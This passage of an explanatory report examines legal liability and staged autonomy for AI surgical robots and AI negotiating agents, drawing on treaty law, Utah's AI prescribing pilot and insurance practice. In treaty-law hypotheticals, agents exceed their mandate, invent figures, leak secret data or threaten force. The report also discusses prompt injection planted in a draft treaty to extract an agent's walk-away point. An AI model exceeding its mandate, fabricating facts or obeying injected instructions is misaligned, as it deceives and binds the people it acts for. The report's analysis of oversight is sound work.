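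The rule on taking over would need the most change, because a robot halfway through a cut cannot wait for the surgeon. The law could protect surgeons from blame for movements too fast for them to stop, and make the manufacturer responsible for ensuring that the robot signals for help before an irreversible step. Injuries are also harder to trace to a robot than to a car, because surgical patients are already ill and complications can appear days later. It would be hard to trace the cause of an infection after an operation by a surgeon and a robot, though a cut duct recorded on video would be simple.

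With those changes, the British model looks like the best of the five for patients, because they are paid before the companies settle who was at fault, and the cost can still be passed to the company that can fix the software. It would need a backup fund for uninsured or untraceable injuries.

### What insurers cover now

Malpractice insurance generally covers a surgeon's own negligence, including mistakes made with a robot. It was not designed for cases in which the robot injures a patient even though the surgeon did nothing wrong. The manufacturer's product liability insurance should cover those cases, unless the policy excludes AI.

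Some insurers have begun to add such exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in general business insurance. It is unclear whether they would apply to surgical AI that generates movements instead of text or images. Other insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to back a policy for AI errors in 2025. Insurers did not design these products mainly for injuries to patients. An AI prescribing pilot in Utah, described in a later section, has its own malpractice cover.

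Reed Smith advises companies to check their insurance policies for gaps and exclusions before the new European rules apply. Under Italy's decree, a person harmed by AI can ask the allegedly responsible party for its insurance details, which that party must provide within 30 days. The injured person can then sue the insurer directly up to the policy limit, but this right is of little use if the policy excludes the robot.

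Insurers also lack the data to set a fair price. After 300 operations without an injury, the robot's true injury rate could still be as high as 1%. At $400,000 per injury, an insurer that assumed a 1% rate would charge $4,000 per operation before its own costs, five times the $800 that would cover a 0.2% rate. The price could fall as the robot completed more operations safely, but few hospitals might be willing to pay it until then.

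## Whether an AI agent can commit a state

If the law lets a government disown a concession made by its AI agent, the government may lose very little when the agent concedes too much. The law cannot similarly undo a surgical robot's mistake, such as cutting a patient's bile duct.

Under current rules, an AI agent almost certainly cannot consent to a treaty in its own right. But its government may have to honour what the agent wrote if someone with authority approves the message, signs the text without checking it, or lets the deal go ahead. If the agent breaks an existing rule of international law, the government is probably responsible even if it had forbidden the act. These answers rest on cases about ministers, officials and soldiers, because no international court seems to have ruled on a message from an AI agent.

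### Who can consent to a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. The United States has never ratified the convention, but courts treat many of its rules as customary law that applies to every state.

Under Article 7, some people can represent a state because of their office. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can perform every act needed to conclude a treaty, but an ambassador can only adopt the wording of a treaty with the host country. Other people need full powers, a document in which a state names the person who may represent it, unless the states' practice or other circumstances show that they meant to do without one.

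The convention describes full powers as designating "a person or persons". Its drafters presumably meant human beings, and another government would have good grounds to refuse full powers naming a computer program. Under Article 8, an act by an unauthorised person has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it, and it would be odd to give an unauthorised program's acceptance more effect than that.

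States sometimes confirm unauthorized acts. In 1951 a delegate signed a convention on the names of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, although he had authority from only one of them, and later ratification made up for the missing authority. Confirmation may not need a document. If a ministry learns that its agent has accepted a deal and starts to carry it out, the other side can argue that the ministry has confirmed the deal.

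Two governments could also give their agents a limited role in advance, because the convention lets states express consent by any means they agree on. For example, their foreign ministers might sign a treaty that allows the agents to set each year's fishing quota between 8,000 and 12,000 tonnes. The ministers would give the consent by signing, and the agents would only choose a number within that range.

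Under Article 47, if a representative has authority to consent to a treaty but ignores a specific restriction on that authority, the state cannot use this to escape the treaty unless it had told the other negotiating states about the restriction beforehand. A ministry that revealed the most its agent may offer would give away its bargaining position. But it could safely announce that the agent has no authority to accept anything, since that discloses no figure.

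### Fabricated facts and manipulated agents

Suppose a minister signs a fisheries treaty because the ministry's agent reported that a cod stock had doubled, but the agent had made the figure up. Article 48 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state invalidate its consent to a treaty if it was mistaken about a fact that was an essential basis for that consent. The state loses this right if its own conduct contributed to the error, or if the circumstances should have alerted it to a possible error. The ministry chose the agent, and language models are known to invent figures, so a plea of error would probably fail. In *Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), the International Court of Justice rejected Thailand's plea of error over a map partly because the officials who had received it were well placed to spot the mistake.

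The ministry would have a better case if the false figure came from the other side. If the other side's officials knew it was false, Article 49, on fraud, should apply. If their agent had invented the figure and they passed it on in good faith, this would be hard to call fraud, and the ministry would have to plead error and show that it had no reason to doubt the figure.

Fraud might also cover a manipulated agent, for example if a government hid a prompt injection in a draft treaty. But if the injection only made the agent reveal its walk-away point, and the minister then read and understood the text she signed, a tribunal might not accept that fraud had induced her to sign. She would have got a worse deal, but she would not have been misled about what the treaty contained. The ministry would also have to prove who planted the instructions. If a government outside the talks did it, Article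 49 would not apply, because it covers only fraud by another negotiating state.

### Promises outside treaties

Governments can also bind themselves without a treaty. In July 1919 Denmark's envoy told Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, that Denmark wanted recognition of its sovereignty over all of Greenland and hoped Norway would not object. Denmark was also willing not to oppose Norway's claim to Spitsbergen. Eight days later, Ihlen told the envoy that Norway "would not make any difficulties" and wrote a short note of the conversation. Norway later refused to confirm this in writing, and in 1931 it declared that it was occupying part of eastern Greenland.

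The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, ruled against Norway in *Eastern Greenland* (1933). The judges considered it "beyond all dispute" that such a reply from a foreign minister, on a matter within his responsibilities, bound his country (judgment reproduced by WorldCourts). Norway objected that Ihlen would have refused if he had known that Denmark planned to extend its trade monopoly to the whole island. The judges replied that Norway could have foreseen this. By the same reasoning, a foreign minister who approved an agent's answer without considering its consequences could not expect to withdraw it later.

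In *Nuclear Tests*, the International Court of Justice (1974) went further by holding France to a promise for which it had received nothing in return. Australia had sued to stop French nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the Pacific. In June 1974 a French embassy wrote that the coming tests would, "in the normal course of events", be the last of their kind. The president and the defence minister later repeated the promise without that qualification. The judges held that a public statement, spoken or written, binds a state that intends to bind itself, even if no other state accepts it. They found that France had committed itself, although Australia's attorney-general had dismissed one of the French statements as falling far short of an undertaking.

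The judges considered the missing phrase important. In French it was a single word, *normalement*, and an agent shortening a minister's text could easily delete such a word and turn a forecast into a promise.

The speaker's office mattered in both cases. Software holds no office, so an agent's message can only count as the statement of a person or institution behind it. If the foreign minister approved the text, it is the minister's statement. If the minister announced that the agent speaks for the government on quotas, the other side can argue that the announcement covers the agent's later messages on them. A fisheries minister's approval might also be enough, since the ICJ accepted in a 2006 judgment between Congo and Rwanda that other representatives can sometimes bind a state in their own fields.

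If nobody approved the message or announced that the agent had any authority, the other government would have to show that the state intended to bind itself by words that none of its officials had read. That would be difficult, because the ICJ interprets statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom of action.

### Threats and other wrongful acts

A promise binds a state only if someone with authority made or approved it, but a state can be responsible for a wrongful act that nobody authorised. *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by a UN body of legal experts called the International Law Commission, sets out the main rules. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ, such as a ministry, is the state's own conduct. Article 5 extends this to people and bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private company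 that runs immigration checks. Under Article 7, their conduct still counts as the state's when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible for officers who killed a French citizen after he refused to give them money, because they had used their official position to commit the crime.

An AI agent is not obviously an organ, a person or an entity in this sense. The simplest view is that the ministry acts through the agent, as it would through any other equipment. If a neighbour supplies the tracks of its fishing boats under a treaty that requires secrecy, and the agent passes them to a third government, the ministry has broken the treaty, even if it told the agent to keep the data secret.

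An AI agent's threat could also put a state in breach of the UN Charter, which forbids unlawful threats of force. If a ministry's agent threatened to sink a neighbour's trawlers, the state could be in breach as soon as the neighbour received the message. The government could reply that no official had meant it, and a prompt withdrawal would make that more believable, but the neighbour might already have put its navy on alert. Any treaty obtained through the threat would be void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention.

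A message that a foreign hacker sends through the agent is normally not the state's conduct. Under Article 11 of the responsibility rules, it becomes the state's conduct if the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. In 1980 the ICJ held that Iran had done this when its leaders endorsed the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran. A minister who at first defended a hacked message as tough bargaining could also make it the state's conduct.

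A state is liable only if an act is attributable to it and breaches an obligation. An agent that merely offers too much fish breaks no rule of international law. The International Law Commission's commentary (2001) therefore separates attribution from the question of who can make commitments for a state.

### An agent that gives away too much cod

In a hypothetical case, a coastal state uses an agent in its yearly talks with a neighbour over cod. The agent's secret mandate allows the neighbour to catch up to 12,000 tonnes in the coastal state's waters. The agent exceeds its instructions, as agents have done in tests, and writes, "We agree to 15,000 tonnes." The neighbour's foreign minister accepts. The neighbour's fishing companies spend €1.5 million preparing boats for the extra 3,000 tonnes, and two weeks later the coastal state objects.

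| What else happened | Does the coastal state have to allow 15,000 tonnes? |
|---|---|
| Its ministry had said that only the minister could accept a deal | No. The neighbour knew that the agent had no authority |
| Nothing | Probably not. Nobody with authority consented |
| The agent had settled the last three quotas, and the ministry honoured them all | Arguable. This practice may show that both states had stopped requiring full powers |
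| An official with full powers signed the text without noticing the figure | Yes, unless the treaty still needs ratification. The limit was secret, and failing to read the text is a poor excuse |
| The minister announced the deal at a press conference before objecting | Probably. The announcement looks like confirmation |

In the second case, the neighbour's best argument would be estoppel, which stops a state from going back on a clear statement once another state has relied on it in good faith and been harmed as a result. The neighbour could point to the €1.5 million as its harm, but it would find it harder to show that it was entitled to rely on the agent.

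*Gulf of Maine* (1984), an ICJ boundary case between Canada and the United States, suggests that the coastal state was not committed. Canada had relied on a letter from an official in the US Bureau of Land Management that seemed to accept a method of drawing the boundary. The judges held that Canada could not treat a letter on a technical matter from such an official as the US government's position on its borders. A neighbour that knew it was dealing with software could have asked the coastal state's minister to confirm the figure. The neighbour would have a stronger case if the ministry had hidden the agent's role, because the neighbour might then reasonably have believed that an authorised official was writing.

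### The same offer between companies

A company in the coastal state's position would probably have to honour the deal. The UN's trade-law commission adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national legislation (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under the model law, a contract cannot be invalid solely because no human reviewed the steps that formed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result alone does not change this.

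An optional article softens the rule by preventing the other party from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. If earlier quotas had been between 10,000 and 12,000 tonnes, an offer of 15,000 would look generous but believable, so a trading partner could probably rely on it. An offer of 150,000 tonnes, with one zero too many, would be an obvious mistake.

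Private law can also compensate people for relying on a false statement when there is no contract to enforce. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay its passenger 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal member saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. The case is a weak precedent. In a message to fellow private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. International law has no settled equivalent that would let the neighbour recover its €1.5 million without first showing that the coastal state was bound.

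The difference makes some sense, because businesses exchange too many automated messages to check each one, while a foreign ministry that receives a surprising offer can call the other government to check. But governments also make ordinary purchases, which contract law usually covers. A ministry's agent could therefore commit the ministry to buying embassy furniture more easily than to a fishing quota.

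### Disagreement over intent

Scholars disagree about how an agent's message relates to the intentions of the person using it. UNCITRAL's guide treats automated systems as tools with no will of their own, so their output is attributed to the user. The drafters considered a rule for determining the user's intent, but left this to judges. The legal scholar L. H. Scholz, quoted in *Agentic commerce*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, argues that vague instructions to an algorithmic agent do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), prefer to apply the law of agency, under which a principal can be bound by what others reasonably believe its agent is authorized to do.

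These views lead to different results for the offer of 15,000 tonnes of cod. If the agent is only a tool, the offer is the ministry's. On Scholz's argument, an instruction to "get the best deal you can" would show too little intent to agree to any particular figure. For Chopra and White, the result would depend on what the ministry had led its neighbour to believe.

Scholz's concern seems stronger for states than for companies, because *Nuclear Tests* made the state's intention decisive and a commitment can bind a whole population for decades. Alfred Rubin argued in 1977 that state practice gave the ICJ little support for treating France's statements as binding at all. But intention cannot be the whole test. Article 47 holds a state to a treaty even if its representative had secret orders not to accept it, so for treaties, what the other side could reasonably believe matters too.

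### Rules a ministry would need

Governments could avoid most of these disputes by settling the agent's status before talks begin. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, have drafted standard terms for companies that use automated systems to make contracts. The European Law Institute has not yet adopted them. Foreign ministers could exchange notes with a similar purpose, and each ministry would need its own rules:

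- The written mandate should list what the agent may discuss, offer and disclose. Software should block any acceptance, promise or threat until a named official approves it.
- The foreign minister should tell the other side which messages come from an AI agent and that none of them commits the government. This would undermine any later claim that the agent appeared to have authority.
- The ministry should keep every message, each version of the mandate and model, and the time of each approval. These records could also hurt it. Ihlen's own minute became evidence against Norway, and a log could show that officials noticed an excessive offer and did nothing.
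- An official with authority to commit the state should confirm the full text, not the agent's summary of it. Staff should check sent messages daily and disown any breach of the mandate at once, before the other side spends money or silence begins to look like consent.

The agent could still explore ideas in "non-papers", the unsigned documents that diplomats already use to float proposals without committing anyone. Any required confirmation would have to remain a real decision. If a minister approved every deal within minutes for several years, the neighbour could argue that approval had become a formality and that the agent's word was enough to commit the state.

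## How autonomy is being extended step by step

Regulators have already let software make some medical decisions without a doctor, and their approach is the best guide to how surgical and diplomatic agents might gain authority. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that diagnoses an eye disease by itself. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot meant to let an AI system renew prescriptions.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

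Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many never have them. IDx-DR, an AI system from a company founded by the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, analyses photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary clinic, without a doctor interpreting them. The result is either a referral to a specialist or a repeat test in 12 months.

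Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system at ten primary-care clinics on 900 people with diabetes and no known history of diabetic retinopathy. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the software's results.

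Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software flagged 173 of them (87%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). Both rates exceeded the targets set in advance, which were 85% and 82.5%. But the confidence interval for the detection rate ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true rate could be below its target.

Errors in this test are fairly easy to recover from. If 100 of every 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would miss about 13 of them and send about 94 other people to a specialist unnecessarily. The disease usually worsens over years, so the next annual test could find most of the missed cases in time.

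The company accepted liability for the software's diagnoses and carried malpractice insurance. Abràmoff reasoned that a family doctor who cannot read a retinal image should not be held responsible for the software's reading of it. The company's acceptance of liability applied only when a clinic used the test as the label directed, and a patient would still have to show that a wrong result had harmed her.

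### How Utah's prescription pilot works

Doctronic, a start-up founded in 2023, runs a medical chatbot and a video service with human doctors. Its contract with the state is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025. Utah agreed not to enforce the laws that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, provided that Doctronic kept to this procedure:

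1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a doctor.
3. The software asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
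4. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor.

The system cannot start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, from vitamin E to antidepressants and blood thinners. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor.

Human review shrinks in three phases. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision after it is made. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds that the system must prove consistently safe in one phase before the next begins.

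These numbers are small for the range of drugs. Spread evenly, 250 patients would be little more than one per drug. Even if none of them suffered serious harm, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a stricter rule, under which doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. That rule would give much better evidence about blood thinners, but the signed agreement counts patients across the whole programme.

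### What the first results show

Utah has published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to doctors, who considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious.

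Out of 1,000 requests, then, the software would recommend about 720 renewals, and a doctor would want more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving about 65 of them. If nothing improved before the third phase, all 65 would go to the pharmacy, and doctors would later review three to seven of them. Most of these renewals would probably do no harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early status report, notes that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that Doctronic's analysis rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst.

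The 91% figure is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the doctors judged each case from information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a stomach ulcer, the doctor might also approve a blood thinner without knowing about the ulcer. Access to the patient's records would provide an independent check, and in May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require it (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The results also do not show how often two doctors would disagree about the same patients.

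Fortune (2026) reported that Doctronic's founders had said tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. But in October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). So far, the pilot has therefore produced evidence only about an AI system that advises doctors, not one that acts without them.

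### Who objected, and who would pay

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. They had learned of it only after it was live, and they argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing each case. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that a blood thinner can become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) also reports that the FDA has signalled no plan to intervene. The state did remove some drugs from the list. The Associated Press reports several, including one for irregular heartbeats, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two.

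Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's. The agreement preserves patients' existing legal claims and requires the company to cover the state's losses, but it does not guarantee that an injured patient will be paid. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget, considers the contract unclear about the company's accountability. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a system accepted for one use gains others with less scrutiny.

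Utah announced three more pilots on 5 October 2026. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists their tasks as refilling prescriptions, planning pelvic-floor exercises and prescribing for acne. Nolla Health's acne app can start new treatments, which Doctronic cannot. Doctors review prescriptions for the app's first 100 patients before they are issued. For the next 400 patients, they review prescriptions weekly after they are issued, and from then on they review at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

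Starting a treatment is a bigger step than renewing one, but Nolla is limited to eight creams and gels whose likely side effects are dryness and peeling. The state also consulted the licensing board this time, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company is exploring birth control, and Mello's warning will apply more strongly if it makes that move. Each prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it, so the clinician could be blamed for the machine's mistakes.

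### The common pattern

Both cases have most of the same five elements:

| | Eye test | Doctronic pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow domain | One disease, in people not already diagnosed with it | Renewals of listed drugs |
| Measured comparison | Expert graders, before the FDA authorised it | Doctors' decisions, during use |
| Staged removal of review | None; the software worked alone from the start | Before issue, then afterwards, then by sample |
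| Named payer | The maker, for use as labelled | An insured company, with claims left to ordinary law |
| Power to stop | The FDA can order a recall | The state can end the agreement at any time |

The eye test's maker completed the comparison first, so it didn't need stages. Utah began with much less evidence and relies on its stages to produce more, which is reasonable only while someone checks each decision before it takes effect. Waymo combined the two approaches by having its cars drive with a person ready to take over before they carried passengers without one.

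In the middle phase of Utah's plan, doctors review prescription renewals after they are issued. This works because a doctor who finds a bad renewal can call the patient and cancel it, but there is no safe equivalent for an irreversible surgical cut. As a partial substitute, the robot could announce the cut, wait ten seconds and proceed unless the surgeon stopped it, but this would count a distracted surgeon's silence as consent.

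### A ladder for surgery

Surgical robots would have to gain authority one task at a time, starting with those in which a surgeon can correct a mistake:

| Task | Serious error | Evidence needed before the robot does it without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the camera | The surgeon loses sight of a bleeding vessel | Several hundred operations with few overrides and no added injuries |
| Suction | The tip pulls away a clot and restarts bleeding | Tests on live animals with real bleeding and a limit on force, then supervised use in patients |
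| Suturing | The join leaks days later | A randomised comparison of leaks, with at least 30 days' follow-up |
| One irreversible step, such as cutting the cystic duct | The robot cuts the main bile duct | About 1,000 operations without that injury, or a larger randomised trial, plus an independent check of the anatomy |
| A whole procedure | The robot meets something it cannot handle, and nobody can finish | Evidence for every task above, a trial at many hospitals, results for unusual anatomy and timed takeover drills |

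Suturing may be easier to prove safe than its difficulty suggests, because the bad outcome is common enough to measure in a fairly small trial. If 5% of surgeon-sewn bowel joins leaked, a trial would need about 235 patients in each arm to exclude a doubling of that rate. The same test for bile duct injuries, which are rarer, would need about 4,100 in each arm.

Success on one task is weak evidence that a robot can do the next. Even if a robot's camera has followed the instruments through 10,000 operations, the robot may not be able to tell one duct from another. Performing a whole procedure is a larger step still because it includes dissection, which learned policies have hardly attempted.

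A hospital also needs a rule for returning a robot to a lower level of autonomy. Gumbs and colleagues call for monitoring with automatic suspension thresholds. For example, the maker could suspend the cutting function everywhere after two bile duct injuries in a block of 100 operations. A robot that matched the surgeons' injury rate of 0.3% would trigger the rule in about 4% of such blocks, and one that injured 3% of patients would trigger it in about 80%.

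### A ladder for diplomacy

Tono Pérez-Hernández, a diplomat who works on AI governance, describes the lower stages of a diplomatic ladder. Pérez-Hernández, in *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, proposes agents that prepare a briefing by 7 a.m., draft texts and simulate other delegations' reactions to a proposal. He wants governments to try them in low-stakes settings first, and he reserves political judgement and relationships for people. The last two stages below go further than his proposal:

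| Task | Serious error | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | The agent omits a change in a rival's position | Staff compare a sample of briefings with the original documents and count omissions as well as false statements |
| Drafting | A word commits the government to more than it intended | Blind reviewers compare the agent's drafts with those of officials |
| Rehearsal | The ministry prepares for the wrong objections | The agent records its predictions before real meetings and beats a simple guess that each delegation will repeat its last position |
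| Routine technical talks | The agent exceeds its mandate or reveals it | Months in which the agent proposes each message and an official decides; attacks by a team trying to extract the mandate; the other government's agreement to deal with software |
| Live negotiation | A threat or concession changes the dispute before anyone can correct it | Success in many technical talks, including with hostile counterparts; no known test would be enough by itself |

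Drafting needs its own test because small differences in wording can change a resolution's meaning. Pérez-Hernández notes that "took note of" is neutral in a resolution, while "welcomed" implies endorsement. An agent could summarise a debate perfectly and still choose the wrong phrase.

The first three tasks stay inside the ministry, but in technical talks the agent's words reach another government. A long record of good briefings is therefore no evidence that the agent can keep a secret under pressure. The closest equivalent to Utah's first phase is to let the agent propose messages while an official decides which to send, but nobody will learn how the other side would have answered the messages the official rejected.

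A foreign ministry would also need two provisions that Utah wrote into a contract. Someone with no stake in the talks should have the power to suspend the agent. Since no insurer can compensate a country for a bad treaty, a named official would have to answer for each decision to extend the agent's authority.

### Competing forecasts

Technology executives have made the boldest predictions about surgery. In April 2025 Elon Musk wrote that robots would surpass good surgeons within a few years and the best within about five. He pointed to Neuralink, his brain-implant company, which uses a robot to insert electrodes because people cannot match its speed and precision. In January 2026 he predicted that Tesla's humanoid robot would outperform the best surgeons within about three years, arguing that software, chips and mechanical dexterity were all improving exponentially.

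Surgeons disagree about autonomous robots. Uday Devgan did the first ten operations with a cataract robot from Horizon Surgical Systems in October 2025. He fully controlled the robot in five and combined control with supervision in the other five, so those already involved some autonomy. He told Guttman Krader, in *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, that he was "100% certain" he would see an autonomous robot outperform the top 1% of cataract surgeons during his career. He bases his confidence on how fast the system has improved since those first operations. He still expects a surgeon to supervise every operation, possibly from thousands of miles away.

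Khanna and colleagues concluded in March 2025 that robots would not replace surgeons for the foreseeable future. They argued that operations are less predictable than road traffic and that surgeons rely on tacit knowledge they cannot put into words. The argument about tacit knowledge has weakened, since robots that learn by imitation do not need anyone to write the skill down. The argument about unpredictability still holds, given how much preparation people did for the gallbladder robot.

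Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has worked on surgical robots for years, argued in 2025 that robots' physical skills would improve much more slowly than language models. He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and no comparable body of data exists for robot movement. Axel Krieger's results with the gallbladder robot led the *Guardian* to report in July 2025 that human trials could begin within a decade.

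These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Musk predicts what a machine will be able to do, Krieger gives a timetable for trials, and Khanna and colleagues discuss the whole profession. Even a robot that matched the best surgeons tomorrow would need years of trials to show it, so routine operations without a surgeon are very unlikely within Musk's three years. Devgan's prediction is more plausible because cataract surgery is short, standardised and done on a small target that the robot can hold still. But learned policies moved from dead pig organs to living rabbits in little more than a year, so the slow forecasts could also be wrong.

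### When the alternative is no surgeon

Comparing a robot with a good surgeon may be unfair to patients who cannot reach a surgeon. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* puts the worldwide shortfall at about 143 million operations a year. Suppose that 10% of patients with some condition die without an operation, 0.5% die when a surgeon operates and 2% would die if a robot operated. The robot's death rate would be four times the surgeon's, but it would still save 80 of every 1,000 patients who could not otherwise have the operation.

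The eye test provides evidence for this argument. In a randomised trial published in 2024, Wolf and colleagues offered young people with diabetes either the autonomous test during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed the examination within six months, compared with 22% of the second. Utah makes a similar case for its pilot. Doctronic reports in its proposal that all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary-care doctors in at least some areas. The company initially charged $4 per renewal.

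The argument is harder to apply to surgery. An eye test needs only a camera and someone to hold it, but an operation needs anaesthesia, sterile instruments, blood and nursing care. It also needs a surgeon on hand in case the robot stops, and these patients cannot reach one. Khanna and colleagues add that autonomy would make robots even more expensive, when poorer countries already cannot afford them. Devgan himself does not expect his robot to solve staff shortages. He thinks it will be valuable for bringing every surgeon up to the standard of the best.

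A robot is also rarely the only way to provide surgery. In Mozambique, trained clinicians who are not doctors performed 92% of major obstetric operations in district hospitals in 2002, according to a 2007 study by Pereira and colleagues. Money for a robot might save more lives if it were spent on clinicians like these.

Unequal risk is the main ethical objection. Early versions of a robot might operate on patients in poor regions with no surgeon present, while patients in rich regions waited for a safer model and had a surgeon watching. The first group would then suffer most of the injuries, and the maker would use what it learned from them to protect the second. A similar dispute arose in the 1990s, when researchers gave some pregnant women with HIV in poorer countries a placebo, although an effective treatment existed. The researchers argued that these women would otherwise have received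 no treatment, and critics replied that poverty did not justify a lower standard.

Consent does not fully answer this objection, because a patient with a strangulated hernia and no surgeon within reach will agree to almost anything. But withholding the robot would not give her a better choice. To make the terms fairer, the hospital should tell her how the robot's risks compare with those of a surgeon operating and of having no operation. The maker should also pay for any injury, even without proof of fault, and commit to supplying the improved version to the places that tested the first. The access argument is stronger for urgent, life-saving operations than for those that can wait until a surgeon is available.

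### Pressure from rival governments

Access is also an argument for using agents in diplomacy. Pérez-Hernández estimates that three diplomats with well-configured agents could do work that used to require 15. A small country that cannot send anyone to half the meetings at a summit would benefit greatly from an agent that summarises them. If it then relies on agents instead of hiring staff, however, those three diplomats will have to check as much work as a team of 15 would produce.

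Competition could push ministries to give agents more autonomy than the evidence justifies. Suppose an agent gains a ministry two points at the expense of a rival that has no agent, but the agent's failures lose the ministry one point on average. If only one ministry adopts an agent, it gains one point overall and its rival loses two. If both adopt agents, the advantages cancel and each loses one point. Each ministry is better off adopting an agent whatever the other does, so both adopt and end up worse off than if neither had.

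This trap arises only if the agent's advantage is larger than the loss from its failures. If the advantage were only half a point, a ministry would do better to stay out even after its rival had adopted. Nobody has measured either figure for real talks, and secrecy is likely to make ministries misjudge them. Vendors will advertise successes while governments hide the times their agents gave something away, so a minister could rush to match a rival whose agents are performing badly.

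Faster drafting may end human review even if no one decides to end it. If one delegation's agents produce a revised text within minutes, the other side's officials have to delay the talks or read less carefully, and on the last night of a summit they will probably read less carefully. Delegations could agree in advance on a minimum time between receiving a text and deciding on it, and require a named person to confirm the decision. Such rules are easier to enforce than limits on the agents themselves, because each side can see when a draft arrives but cannot inspect the other's software.
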